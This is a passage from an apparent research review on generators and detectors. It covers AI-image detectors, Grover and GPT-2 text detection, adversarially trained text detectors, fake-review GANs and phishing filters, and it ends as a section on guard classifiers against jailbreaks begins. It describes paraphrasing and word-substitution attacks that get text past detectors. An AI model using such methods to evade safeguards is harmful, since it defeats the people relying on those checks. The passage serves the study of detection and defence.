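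Ricker and colleagues could not reproduce the published accuracy. The detector labelled almost all of their own images fake. They traced the problem to file formats. The published difference images for real photographs were JPEGs, which lose some detail, while those for fakes were PNGs, which lose none. When they saved the fakes' difference images as JPEGs too and changed nothing else, accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 50%, and the classifiers labelled nearly every image real because they had learned to recognise JPEG compression. Training on consistently saved files might still produce a working detector, but the published accuracy is not evidence that it would.

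*AEROBLADE*, Ricker and colleagues' own detector, uses a smaller part of the generator. A latent diffusion model works on a compressed code instead of pixels, and a component called an autoencoder converts between the two. The detector uses the autoencoder to convert an image into code and back, then measures how much the result differs from the original with a standard score of visual similarity. It needs no training on labelled images, so it can't learn to rely on file formats as the DIRE classifiers did. The table gives its average precision, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

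| Autoencoder | Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Kandinsky 2.1 | Midjourney 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.992 | 0.777 | 0.878 | 0.924 |
| From Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.716 | 0.996 | 0.879 | 0.997 |
| From Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.543 | 0.623 | 0.999 | 0.858 |
| Lowest error of the three | 0.979 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.996 |

Detection is almost perfect with the autoencoder from the generator that made the images, but it can be close to guessing with the wrong one. Midjourney's autoencoder is secret, but Stable Diffusion 2's works so well on Midjourney images that the two are probably similar. A user can run several autoencoders and keep the lowest error, as in the last row.

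This is the best support in image detection for the idea that a generator can be used to recognise its own images. But the generator's ability to compose a picture doesn't seem to help. That ability lies in the denoising steps, and detection got worse when Ricker and colleagues added more than a couple of them to the reconstruction. The autoencoder only translates the latent code into pixels, and its limitations leave a signature in the image. Ricker and colleagues point out that a company could publish its autoencoder for detection and keep the rest of the generator private.

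An ordinary classifier trained on latent diffusion fakes did slightly better than *AEROBLADE*. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught at least 99.9% of the fakes from each of the seven generators tested, compared with 96.3% to 99.9% for *AEROBLADE*. This suggests that labelled fakes from the right family of generators, where available, are enough to train an effective detector.

Later methods mostly try to make reconstruction faster or more sensitive. *LaRE²* (2024) needs a single denoising step, whereas DIRE takes over two seconds per image on a data-centre chip. *FIRE* (2024) looks at which frequencies in an image are hard to rebuild. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) still lists heavy computation and dependence on the reconstructing model as the approach's two main weaknesses. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator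 Shift* (2026) repeats the original DIRE claim, since corrected, that the method is effective even on unseen diffusion models.

### What else detectors learn from file formats

The JPEG problem extends well beyond DIRE. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) examined GenImage, a large benchmark whose real photographs are JPEGs of many sizes and whose fakes are uncompressed images of a few fixed sizes. They tested a detector trained on GenImage's Midjourney images by showing it real photographs of faces. It labelled 80.5% of them correctly when they were uncompressed, 94.8% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavy compression. The detector was treating compression itself as a sign that a picture was real, since these photographs contained no signs of generation for compression to destroy.

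The detectors also relied on image size, making more mistakes on real photographs that were about as large as the fakes they had trained on. Grommelt and colleagues retrained them on real and fake images with matched compression, similar sizes and the same mix of subjects. This left less than a quarter of the training images, but a ResNet-50's average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%.

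They list a similar mismatch in the data behind most of the results above, including the diffusion images in the frozen-CLIP tests. Some of CLIP's advantage might therefore come from format differences, although the detectors it beat were tested on the same files.

*A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) avoids the problem by testing on real and generated images in raw format. The fakes are made from descriptions of the real photographs, so detectors can't use subject matter to identify them either. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) does nearly the opposite of training on attacks. It builds a statistical model of real images and flags images that fit the model poorly.

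### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

ProGAN's images are still useful for training. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) trained a detector on them alone and reached 97.3% average accuracy on Ojha and colleagues' benchmark, where the frozen-CLIP methods had scored between 81% and 84%. The attack samples were the same, so the gain came from better ways of learning from them. But the benchmark's generators all date from before 2023, so the score is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on images from the generators people use now.

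In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broadest tests so far of a detector for altered faces in video. Their detector, GenD, starts from a general-purpose vision model and adjusts only 0.03% of its weights, those that rescale the signals between layers. They trained it on FaceForensics++ and tested it on 14 other datasets released between 2019 and 2025. They tried CLIP, Meta's Perception Encoder and Meta's DINOv3 as the starting model.

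| Average AUROC on 14 collections | CLIP | Perception Encoder | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, with a linear layer | 0.760 | 0.707 | 0.749 |
| With the rescaling weights adjusted | 0.903 | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| Full GenD method | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.916 |

Two recent competitors averaged 0.884 and 0.885 on the same videos. The first row shows that frozen features, despite their earlier success, do a mediocre job on face manipulation. Training a tiny part of the network on deepfakes added between 14 and 21 points. Training all of it led to rapid overfitting, much as it had with CLIP and ProGAN. GenD also beats the published scores of the self-blending detector on the three collections where the comparison is most direct, with an AUROC of 0.871 against 0.724 on the hardest of them. Self-blended images therefore no longer produce the best results, but because the networks differ, this doesn't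 settle which training data are better.

Yermakov and colleagues also tested whether fake videos are more useful for training when paired with their real originals. They built 20 training sets that included each fake's original and 20 of the same size that didn't. Detectors trained on the paired sets did better on new collections and overfitted more slowly, presumably because the manipulation was the only consistent difference between the real and fake videos. Self-blended images are made from real images and so always have a matching original, which may be part of why they worked so well.

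On DeepSpeak v2, a dataset from 2025, GenD's AUROC was only 0.777 to 0.794, depending on the vision model. GenD also needs a face that software can find and align, and nobody has tested it against an attacker trying to evade it.

Yermakov and colleagues compared detectors trained on deepfake collections from 2019, 2021 and 2025. The detector trained on the 2025 fakes did well on its own collection but poorly on older ones. The detector trained on the 2019 fakes matched or beat it on a wider range of tests, including many recent ones. This suggests that better attackers don't necessarily produce better training data, but the collections differ in more than age, so the comparison doesn't isolate attacker quality. The researchers attribute the result to the variety of methods in the older collection, and recommend training on old and new fakes together.

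## A news generator that detected its own output

Zellers and colleagues took the full weights of their news generator, Grover, and trained them further to recognise fake text. None of the image detectors described so far were built this way from a generator. They concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, and their result is still the best-known evidence for the everyday claim.

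### How Grover learned to write and then to detect

Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in early 2019. Grover processes text from left to right and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To train it, Zellers and colleagues collected 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites and repeatedly adjusted the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. Grover generates text by drawing a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A user can supply a headline, a date and the name of a news site, and Grover writes an article to match. The researchers trained three versions, with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion weights.

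Grover was trained to predict real news, and no reader or detector scored its writing, so nothing in the training rewarded deception. Its output could still mislead people. Paid raters gave human-written propaganda an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and 2.42 after Grover had rewritten it. But Grover can only show whether learning to write helps with detection, not whether learning to attack does.

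The researchers built the largest detector from Grover's weights at training step 700,000, while the generator used the weights from step 800,000. They chose the earlier checkpoint to limit the overlap between the two, but the detector still shared seven-eighths of the generator's training. They added a special marker at the end of each article and a single layer that converts the network's internal state at that marker into a verdict of "human" or "machine". Then they trained the network on 5,000 human-written articles and 5,000 of Grover's, and tested it on another 8,000. The verdict concerns only who wrote an article, regardless of whether it is true, so a false story by a human propagandist counts as "human".

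### What lies behind the 92%

Grover's headline accuracy is 92%, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors, although the best other model in the results table scored 70.1%. Guessing would score 50%. The other models included GPT-2 and BERT, a Google model that learned language by filling in missing words using the text on both sides. BERT classifies text well but is not a text generator.

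| Detector | Parameters | Text from 1.5-billion Grover | Text from 355-million Grover | Text from 124-million Grover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover | 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover | 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 67.7% | 73.2% | 81.8% |
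| BERT | 110 million | 67.2% | 75.0% | 82.0% |

Much of Grover's lead is due to its size. The Grover detector that scored 92% was more than four times as large as its largest rival. On text from the biggest generator, it beat GPT-2 by 21.5 points. The lead falls to 9.4 points when both detectors have 355 million parameters, and to 3.6 points when both have 124 million.

Grover and GPT-2 share an architecture, so at equal size the difference between them comes mainly from their training data. GPT-2 was trained on many kinds of web pages, and Grover on news. Training on news could help a detector learn how real news normally reads. It could also help because the detector and the generator learned from the same articles and so make similar predictions. The table can't distinguish between these explanations. BERT got some extra training on the same news, but on less than 4% as many passages as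 the largest Grover.

Zellers and colleagues also suspect that a detector that reads from left to right, as the generator does, can spot the generator's mistakes more easily, but the evidence for this is thin. On text from the largest generator, GPT-2, which reads left to right, beat BERT, which doesn't, by 2.1 points at one detector size and 0.5 at the other, even though only BERT had the extra news training. On text from the two smaller generators, BERT was ahead at both detector sizes.

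The everyday claim is about a detector that shares the generator's weights. Only three results in the table involve shared weights, the 91.6%, 91.0% and 90.0% that each Grover scored on its own text. The other pairings of two Grovers used separate networks trained on the same news. The 355-million-parameter Grover beat GPT-2 of the same size by 13.8 points on Grover's own text, and by 9.4 and 10.7 points on text from the other two Grovers. Sharing the generator's weights may therefore add a few points, but most of the lead remained without them. A bigger network can also make up for not having those weights. The 340-million-parameter BERT scored 93.7% on the smallest Grover's articles, while a detector built from that Grover's own weights scored 90.0%.

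Some of Grover's advantage may also come from how well each detector set its threshold for calling an article machine-written. In a second version of the test, the detector saw two articles with the same headline, one human-written and one machine-written, and only had to give the machine-written one the higher score. On text from the middle-sized Grover, the smallest BERT's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 90.9%, passing the smallest Grover's 88.5%. BERT could evidently tell many of the articles apart in pairs but was less accurate when it had to apply one threshold to all of them.

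### Why a generator might recognise its own text

Zellers and colleagues begin their explanation with how Grover picks words. Drawing a very improbable word can send an article off course, so they used nucleus sampling. At each step, the program ranks words by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen share p, and draws only from those. If p is 96%, the program discards the words that make up the remaining 4% of the probability, known as the tail.

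Human writers do use words from the tail. If Grover's probabilities were accurate, a human article would contain about four such words in every hundred, and the chance that an article of n words contained none would be

p^n = 0.96^n

For 100 words this is 1.7%, and for 500 words it is about one in 700 million. An article from Grover never contains a word from the tail, so a detector that could locate the cut-off at every step would have an almost perfect test. But the cut-off depends on the generator's own probabilities, and a model with different probabilities would put it elsewhere. Grover may be the best detector of its own articles because it can locate the cut-off most accurately.

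Removing the cut-off doesn't hide the generator either. Grover was trained only on human text, so once a few odd words appear in an article, it is continuing text unlike its training data, and its output drifts further from normal as the article goes on. Detection was hardest with p between about 94% and 98%, and the table uses the hardest setting for each pair of detector and generator. That setting was considerably lower for BERT than for Grover of a similar size. This fits the explanation, since cutting off more of the tail gave BERT little extra evidence to use.

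OpenAI's own study of GPT-2 contains stronger evidence that detectors learn the sampling method. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) trained detectors on text sampled in different ways and tested each detector on every kind of text. One detector was trained on text from the largest GPT-2, with each word sampled from only the 40 most probable. It scored 99% on more text of that kind but 50% on text that the same model sampled from its whole vocabulary. A detector trained on nucleus sampling with a range of cut-offs scored at least 94% on every kind of GPT-2 text.

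The formula also implies that short texts should be hard to judge, because missing tail words are harder to detect in a small sample. Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) saw this in *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover*, a student project with only eight articles. Grover labelled its own articles "human" when they were cut to fewer than five sentences.

This kind of self-recognition has little to do with understanding deception. The trace comes from a sampling setting and would be there whether Grover was writing propaganda or a weather report. The trace can also fade when someone alters the generator. Zellers and colleagues report that Grover detected 96% of news articles by the largest GPT-2 without training on any GPT-2 text. But when researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing, Grover detected only a small share of the generated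 text, though it almost never mislabeled human text as machine-written.

### OpenAI's apparently opposite result

Solaiman and colleagues built OpenAI's GPT-2 detector from RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained successor to BERT that, like BERT, reads in both directions and doesn't generate text. It identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy. They report that RoBERTa consistently beat a GPT-2 of the same size trained for the same task, though they give no figures for the comparison. They describe this as partly contrary to the Grover result, and explain that a network that doesn't have to write can use a more flexible design, including one that looks at the words on both sides of each word.

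The two studies compared the generators with different non-generative detectors, BERT for Grover and RoBERTa for GPT-2. *Neural Deepfake Detection with Factual Structure of Text* (2020) adds the missing comparison by testing RoBERTa on Grover's news data. RoBERTa scored 80.7%, and the 355-million-parameter Grover scored 80.8%. The larger of RoBERTa's two versions has about as many parameters as that Grover, so RoBERTa had no size advantage. Its training text also included a large collection of news articles and an open copy of the web pages used to train GPT-2, so it had been trained on writing similar to the human text in both tests.

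So the findings hardly conflict. At equal size, a non-generative model matched Grover at detecting Grover's text and beat GPT-2 at detecting GPT-2's. Grover's 92% came from a detector with 1.5 billion parameters, and neither team tested a non-generative model that large. Together, the two studies support the view that a detector benefits from being large and from training on plenty of the kind of human text it will have to classify. Grover, a generator, had both advantages, but RoBERTa shows that a model can become a strong detector without learning to generate text.

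### How much the labelled examples matter

Even with the generator's own weights, Grover needed many examples of machine-written text to detect it well. When Zellers and colleagues gave it only 16 to 256 articles from the largest generator instead of 5,000, accuracy stayed around 50%. Adding articles from the 355-million-parameter Grover to bring the total back to 5,000 raised accuracy to around 78%. Accuracy approached 92% as articles from the largest generator replaced those from the smaller one.

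This is evidence against the idea that a generator already contains the knowledge a detector needs and that a few labelled examples would be enough to bring it out. But class imbalance could also explain the result. If the training set still contained 5,000 human articles, the detector may have learned to label almost every article human. It would then score 50% on a balanced test even if it gave machine-written articles slightly higher scores. An AUROC would have shown whether the detector was unable to tell the two kinds of article apart or only had a badly placed threshold.

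Other studies also found that text from a weaker version of a generator is a good substitute for training detectors, if the two versions are not too far apart in size. In Solaiman and colleagues' tests, detectors trained on nucleus-sampled text from the smallest GPT-2 scored 79.3% on such text from the largest. Training on text from the second-largest GPT-2 raised this to 95.7%, almost the same as the 96.0% from training on the largest model's text. In *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a wide range of language models and found that detectors trained on a medium-sized model's text also worked on its larger version. None of their detectors worked on every generator. They suggest combining training text from several medium-sized models, which gives a detector varied examples without anyone having to build or release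 the most powerful generator.

### Detecting with a generator's probabilities alone

Training on labelled examples makes it hard to tell what the generator's weights contributed. Some detectors avoid this by using only the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text, without being trained for detection. Solaiman and colleagues tested a simple version that applied a threshold to the total probability the largest GPT-2 assigned to each text. It was right 83% to 85% of the time on text generated by sampling each word from the 40 most probable. A basic classifier that counted words and pairs of words scored 93% to 97%.

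*DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a better method, based on the idea that a model's own text sits near a local peak of probability. If a program changes a few words, the text nearly always becomes less probable, whereas changes to human text may make it more or less probable. The score is

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

where x is the text, x̃ stands for its slightly altered versions and p is the probability under the language model. A high score suggests machine-written text.

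The method was designed for a model to check its own output. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested how well it works when a different model does the checking. They used 23 language models to detect text from 15 others, with 300 human-written and 300 machine-written texts in each test.

Their results for OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, show fairly cleanly how much a generator's own weights help in detecting its text. OPT-6.7B detected its own text with an AUROC of 0.91, slightly better than the other models. Other OPT models, with different weights but similar training, scored 0.87 to 0.89 on the same text. The smallest model from an unrelated family scored 0.86, and a GPT-2 of the same small size scored 0.84.

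Better generators were usually worse at detecting other models' text. OPT-125M, the smallest OPT model, had an AUROC of 0.81 on text from ChatGPT, whereas OPT-6.7B scored 0.58 and GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.45, which is worse than guessing. OPT-125M was the best detector overall, and its average AUROC was only 0.07 below what the generators scored on their own output. Mireshghallah and colleagues also compared saved versions of the same models from different points in training, and the final version was consistently the worst detector.

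They suggest that a small or partly trained model makes less specific predictions, so it assigns high probability to most machine-written text, while a large model makes narrower predictions and assigns high probability only to text from models about as capable as itself. This doesn't contradict the Grover table, in which larger models were better detectors, because Grover was trained on labelled examples. But it does count against the simplest form of the everyday claim, since here models got worse at recognising other models' text as they got better at writing.

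### Training a text detector against an attacker

Unlike Grover, some text generators are trained to fool a detector. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) paired a detector based on RoBERTa with a separate model that paraphrases machine-written text. A language model completed 160,000 documents from their opening words, which gave matched human and machine-written texts. The paraphraser rewrote the machine-written texts, and its reward was the probability the detector gave to each rewrite being human. The detector trained in turn on the human texts, the machine-written originals and the latest rewrites. The two models were co-trained without sharing weights, as in a GAN.

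The table gives average AUROC over eight language models and four collections of human text. Log rank and entropy need no training. Log rank measures how high a language model ranked each word in the text, and entropy measures how uncertain the model was at each step.

| Detector | Original machine text | Reworded by RADAR's paraphraser | Reworded by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
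| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Log rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |

RADAR was slightly worse than its best rivals on original text but far better on text reworded by GPT-3.5, a paraphraser it had never trained against. Log rank scored well below 0.5 on the reworded text, meaning it tended to rate machine text as more human than human writing. RADAR's slight weakness on original text may be avoidable. For one language model, giving machine-written examples slightly more weight in training improved RADAR on both original and reworded text, although Hu and colleagues found this by trying ten settings on the test collections themselves.

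The comparison doesn't show that competition between the two models caused the improvement, because none of the other detectors had trained on reworded text. Hu and colleagues also didn't include a detector trained against a frozen paraphraser.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Iron Sharpens Iron* with their co-trained detector, GREATER. Its attacker estimates which words most affect the detector's classification and replaces them one at a time until the detector labels the text as human-written. It then restores every original word it can without changing that label. The attacker and detector both update at every training step. For the control, the researchers trained the same detector on a fixed set of examples.

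They then tested both on paraphrased text, an attack that GREATER's attacker doesn't use. After one pass through the training data, paraphrasing got 59.0% of previously detected texts past the control and 57.6% past the co-trained detector. After six passes, those figures were 34.1% and 3.5%. This is some of the best evidence in this section that a detector learns more from an attacker that keeps changing than from a fixed collection of attacks.

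The attack success rate ignores false alarms, so a detector that labelled everything "machine" would score 0%, the best possible result. Li and colleagues also report ordinary accuracy on German and Urdu text, where GREATER averaged 69.6%, against 62.2% for the same type of detector without the extra training. That suggests GREATER did more than become readier to label text "machine". But a rival detector trained on a fixed set of altered examples reached 67.8%, so the gain from co-training looks much smaller on this measure. GREATER's own attacker still succeeded 46% of the time against the detector trained to resist it, down from 97% against an ordinary detector.

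### Text from current models

General-purpose language models can now do much of this detection without being built for it. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested models released as recently as November 2026, including Gemini 4, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Fable 5.2, and found that the leading ones can tell from a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it. These models are also among the best writers available, but general ability could explain both skills, as in the hidden-impostor game.

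It is less clear whether a model can recognise its own writing in particular. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the earlier research as contradictory: one study found some ability, another found that models picked whichever answer they thought was best, and a third had mixed results. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could tell their own text from one another's and concluded that they could not. Plain accuracy would have been misleading in that test, because each model had written only a tenth of the samples and one that always denied authorship would have been right 90% of the time.

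Models do seem to react differently to their own text, even if they can't always report the difference. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain five models were about each next word while reading their own answers and those of other models. Every model was least uncertain when reading its own. The effect was largest in models with about 70 billion parameters and essentially absent in those with about 2 billion. This result concerns telling one model's text from another's, not machine text from human text. Models may need further training to report the difference. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work in which a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained to follow instructions recognised its own text across a range of tasks, while the base model, which had only learned to predict text, did badly.

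St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, help explain the contradictions. They tested between 13 and 21 models and found that accuracy depended heavily on the type of text, whether the model saw one sample or two, and whether the conversation presented the text as the user's or the model's own. The models also tended to identify text as their own when they judged it to be well written, so a model that writes well can appear to recognise its own work when comparing it with worse writing. Training on labelled examples in one format improved recognition in others, so the skill can be taught directly. But this training could also make a model favour its own answers when acting as a judge, which is a drawback for developers who want the same model to write and check text.

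## Spam, fake reviews and phishing

Grover only had to detect machine-written text, but review sites need to remove reviews by people who never stayed at the hotel, whether a person or a program wrote the text. Reliable examples of fake reviews are scarce because readers can't tell which reviews are fake, so researchers often have to pay people to write some. Several teams have therefore trained generators to produce more.

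### Enlarging a small set of labelled reviews

In *Detecting Deceptive Reviews using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Aghakhani, Machiry and colleagues (2018) started with 800 positive reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. TripAdvisor users had written half of them, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had written the other half.

FakeGAN has a generator and two discriminators. The main discriminator, which is the detector, learns to separate truthful reviews from deceptive ones, with generated reviews counted as deceptive. The second learns to separate human-written deceptive reviews from generated ones. The generator's reward is the sum of two scores, one for passing as truthful and one for passing as a human-written deceptive review. An unfinished review has no score, so to judge each new word, the program completes the review 16 times and averages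 the scores.

The detector was about 82% accurate after ordinary training on the human-written reviews, and adversarial training raised this to 89%. The comparison is close to a matched control, because both phases used the same network and human-written reviews, and accuracy had levelled off before adversarial training began. However, an earlier method had already reached 89.8% on these reviews without generating any, so the generator only raised a weaker detector to about the accuracy of an existing one.

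The gain also depended on the training setup. Accuracy stayed around 77% with one discriminator update per generator update instead of six. It fell from 83% to 65% in a version with only the main discriminator and a generator that began by imitating truthful reviews. In the successful version, the detector improved even though the generated reviews were unconvincing. The second discriminator ended up telling them from human-written fakes with about 99% accuracy.

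Aghakhani and colleagues report 98% precision (the share of flags that are correct) and 81% recall (the hit rate), but no false-positive rate. If these figures refer to deceptive reviews, as is usual, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of truthful reviews. If they refer to truthful reviews, it wrongly flagged 19% of them.

Stanton and Irissappane (2019), in *GANs for Semi-Supervised Opinion Spam Detection*, used a separate network, the classifier, as the detector. Their system, spamGAN, gives the generator a label, "spam" or "non-spam", and the generator writes a review to match. The discriminator estimates whether the review is real, and the classifier estimates whether it is spam. The classifier trains on real labelled reviews and generated ones together. The generator's reward is

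reward = 2DC / (D + C)

where D is the discriminator's probability that the review is real and C is the classifier's probability for the intended label. A review with D = 0.9 and C = 0.1 earns only 0.18, while one with 0.5 for both earns 0.5.

This generator therefore gets a higher reward when the detector labels its spam correctly, which is the opposite of what a spammer wants. It competes only with the discriminator. Any improvement in the detector is evidence that generated examples are useful, but not that detectors benefit from training against an attacker that tries to evade them.

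The experiment has a good control, which is the same classifier trained only on the real labelled reviews. *Leveraging GPT-2 for Classifying Spam Reviews with Limited Labeled Data* (Irissappane, Yu and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with all three networks built from GPT-2, and again included a classifier without a generator. Both papers used a larger version of the hotel collection, with 1,596 reviews, and set aside a fifth of them for testing. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs.

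| Labelled reviews used for training | Classifier alone | spamGAN | GPT-2 classifier alone | spamGAN with GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (10%) | 72.2% | 70.0% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| About 380 (30%) | 78.6% | 81.1% | 81.2% | 84.9% |
| About 640 (50%) | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| About 890 (70%) | 82.9% | 84.5% | 84.1% | 85.8% |
| About 1,150 (90%) | 82.4% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 86.9% |
| About 1,280 (100%) | 82.7% | 86.2% | 85.1% | 87.5% |

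Generated reviews helped least when labels were scarcest, which is when they should help most. With 128 labelled reviews, the generator lowered the original classifier's accuracy by 2.2 points and raised the GPT-2 version's by 0.7. Stanton and Irissappane attribute this to a GAN needing more examples than that to train. With 380 or more labelled reviews, the generator raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.7 points. Accuracy varied by only one to three points between runs, so these gains are probably real. They are also useful, because each spamGAN did at least as well with half the labelled reviews as its control did with all of them.

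The gain nearly vanished on YelpZip, a larger and more realistic collection of restaurant reviews whose spam labels come from Yelp's own filter. Irissappane and colleagues drew a balanced sample of about 80,000 reviews from it. Adding the generator raised the GPT-2 classifier's accuracy by 0 to 0.5 points, and accuracy stayed below 67% however many labels they used. Most of these figures come from a single run, because training one model took 200 hours. Even the smallest training set had over 6,000 labelled reviews, so generated ones may have had little to add.

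Irissappane and colleagues claim an improvement of at least 7% over earlier methods when labels are limited. On YelpZip, their method beats the best earlier one by 4.4 points using unlabelled reviews, but the GPT-2 classifier alone accounts for 2.5 of those points. On the hotel reviews, adding unlabelled ones usually lowered accuracy, probably because the generator's initial training assigned them spam labels at random.

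Neither spamGAN paper reports a false-positive rate. The papers also don't test a generator frozen before the classifier is trained, so the benefit could come entirely from the extra examples.

### Human deception and machine-written text

Generated reviews can also teach a detector to recognise the wrong thing. In a well-known 2022 study, *Creating and detecting fake reviews of online products*, Salminen, Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write reviews in ten Amazon product categories and then fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect fakes, according to Liu and Poesio's *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (2025). If every fake example comes from GPT-2, a classifier can succeed by recognising GPT-2's style, as Grover did with its own, without learning anything about human deception.

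*Decoding deception in the online marketplace* (Salminen, Mustak and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, reports that the 2022 classifiers clearly outperformed people at detecting both machine-written and human-written fakes. This suggests that the classifiers learned to detect some human deception, but people do this task poorly. The best human accuracy was 65% in a test cited by Liu and Poesio. Attributing the classifiers' performance to the generated reviews would also require a matched control trained without them.

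The 2025 paper treats the two targets as fundamentally different and studies only human-written fakes. Its 307 participants each wrote five reviews of products that don't exist and five of products they had used. A BERT classifier trained on these reviews was 82.6% accurate. It flagged either 13% or 22% of the genuine reviews as fake, depending on which class the published precision and recall refer to.

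Part of that accuracy may come from tone. Of the participants' reviews, 41% of the fake ones were negative but only 13% of the real ones, so labeling every negative review fake would have been right 64% of the time. Salminen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which detectors trained on fake reviews by paid online workers did poorly on real commercial spam. FakeGAN and the hotel tests of spamGAN relied on fake reviews by paid workers.

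Liu and Poesio ran the most direct test of how training on generated reviews affects a detector's performance on human-written ones. Their generator takes the first and last sentences of an existing review and writes new sentences between them. They generated reviews from both genuine and fake originals, added them to RoBERTa's training data under different labels, and tested the model on ordinary reviews. The false-positive rates and d' values in the Yelp table are estimates calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

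| Training data | Fakes caught | Genuine reviews flagged | Accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 46% | 14% | 73.1% | 1.0 |
| Plus reviews generated from fakes, labelled fake | 7% | 0.7% | 69.5% | 1.0 |
| Plus all generated reviews, labelled fake | 5% | 0.2% | 69.1% | 1.2 |
| Plus all generated reviews, labelled like their originals | 51% | 8% | 79.2% | 1.4 |

Adding generated fakes made the detector miss nearly all the human-written ones. This is probably because machine-written style became the easiest sign of a fake, as one generator's fingerprint did for the image detectors. The d' values suggest that the detector could still separate human-written fakes from genuine reviews about as well as before, but its threshold for flagging them had become far too high.

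In the last row, machine-written style appears under both labels, so the detector can no longer use it to separate them. Both error rates fell, which a threshold shift can't explain. Results on Chinese restaurant reviews were almost identical. SpamGAN also generates reviews for both classes, so it avoids the same problem. FakeGAN improved detection even though it labels all its generated reviews deceptive, so generating only one class doesn't always prevent gains.

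Some of the gain in the last row could come from test data leaking into training, even though the experiment has a control trained on the original reviews alone. Liu and Poesio report fine-tuning the generator on the whole dataset, including the reviews they later used for testing, and each generated review kept its original's opening and closing sentences. If any originals came from the test set, the detector was trained on parts of the test reviews with the correct label attached.

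Keeping the original labels raised accuracy by 7.7 points on Amazon reviews, 6.1 on Yelp and 5.2 on the Chinese reviews. On a collection whose fake reviews came from people who had confessed to writing them for money, it raised accuracy by 0.3 points, from 95.8%.

### Language models that write and detect phishing

Phishing emails are meant to trick recipients into giving away passwords, money or access. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested language models on both writing and detecting them. Given suitable context, the models wrote convincing phishing emails, though people using specialised methods wrote more successful ones. The models sometimes detected phishing better than people did, even when the malicious intent wasn't obvious.

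For the detection test, the researchers gave each chatbot only 20 emails, including four from their own inboxes. They asked what each email was for, how suspicious it was, how to respond and how likely it was that an AI had written it. Asking separately about suspicion and AI authorship avoids confusing the detection of suspicious emails with the detection of AI-written ones. But even if all four inbox emails were legitimate, they are too few to reveal much about false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags half of all legitimate mail would still get all four right one time in 16.

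This study also had no matched control, so general language ability could explain both skills.

False alarms matter especially for email because most messages are legitimate. Suppose 1 email in 1,000 is phishing, and a filter catches 95% of phishing but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail. Out of 100,000 emails, 100 are phishing and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate ones. The share of flagged emails that are phishing is

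95 / (95 + 999) = 8.7%

So about ten in eleven warnings are false. Raising the detection rate to 99% brings the share of correct warnings to only 9.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises it to 49%.

The same arithmetic applies to fake reviews, though the effect is smaller because they are more common. FakeGAN's 98% precision comes from a test in which about half the reviews were deceptive. About 13% of the YelpZip reviews were spam before Irissappane and colleagues balanced their sample. At that rate, FakeGAN's precision would be about 87% on the more favourable reading of its scores and about 44% on the less favourable one.

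*SoK* (2025), a survey of phishing written by language models, lists several projects that combine generation with detection, including one that uses a language model to simulate how phishing evolves. The fake-review results suggest how to test a filter trained on such material. Its training data should include generated legitimate mail as well as generated phishing, so that the filter doesn't learn to treat machine-written style as a sign of phishing. Honest senders use language models too, and a filter that relied on style could flag their messages while missing phishing written by people. The test should compare the filter with a control trained on the same real mail without the generated messages, using real mail that arrived after both were trained.

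## Guard classifiers trained on generated jailbreaks

A guard classifier is a separate model that screens what people send to a language model, what the model sends back, or both. Like a spam filter, it has a problem with false alarms, because nearly all users are harmless.

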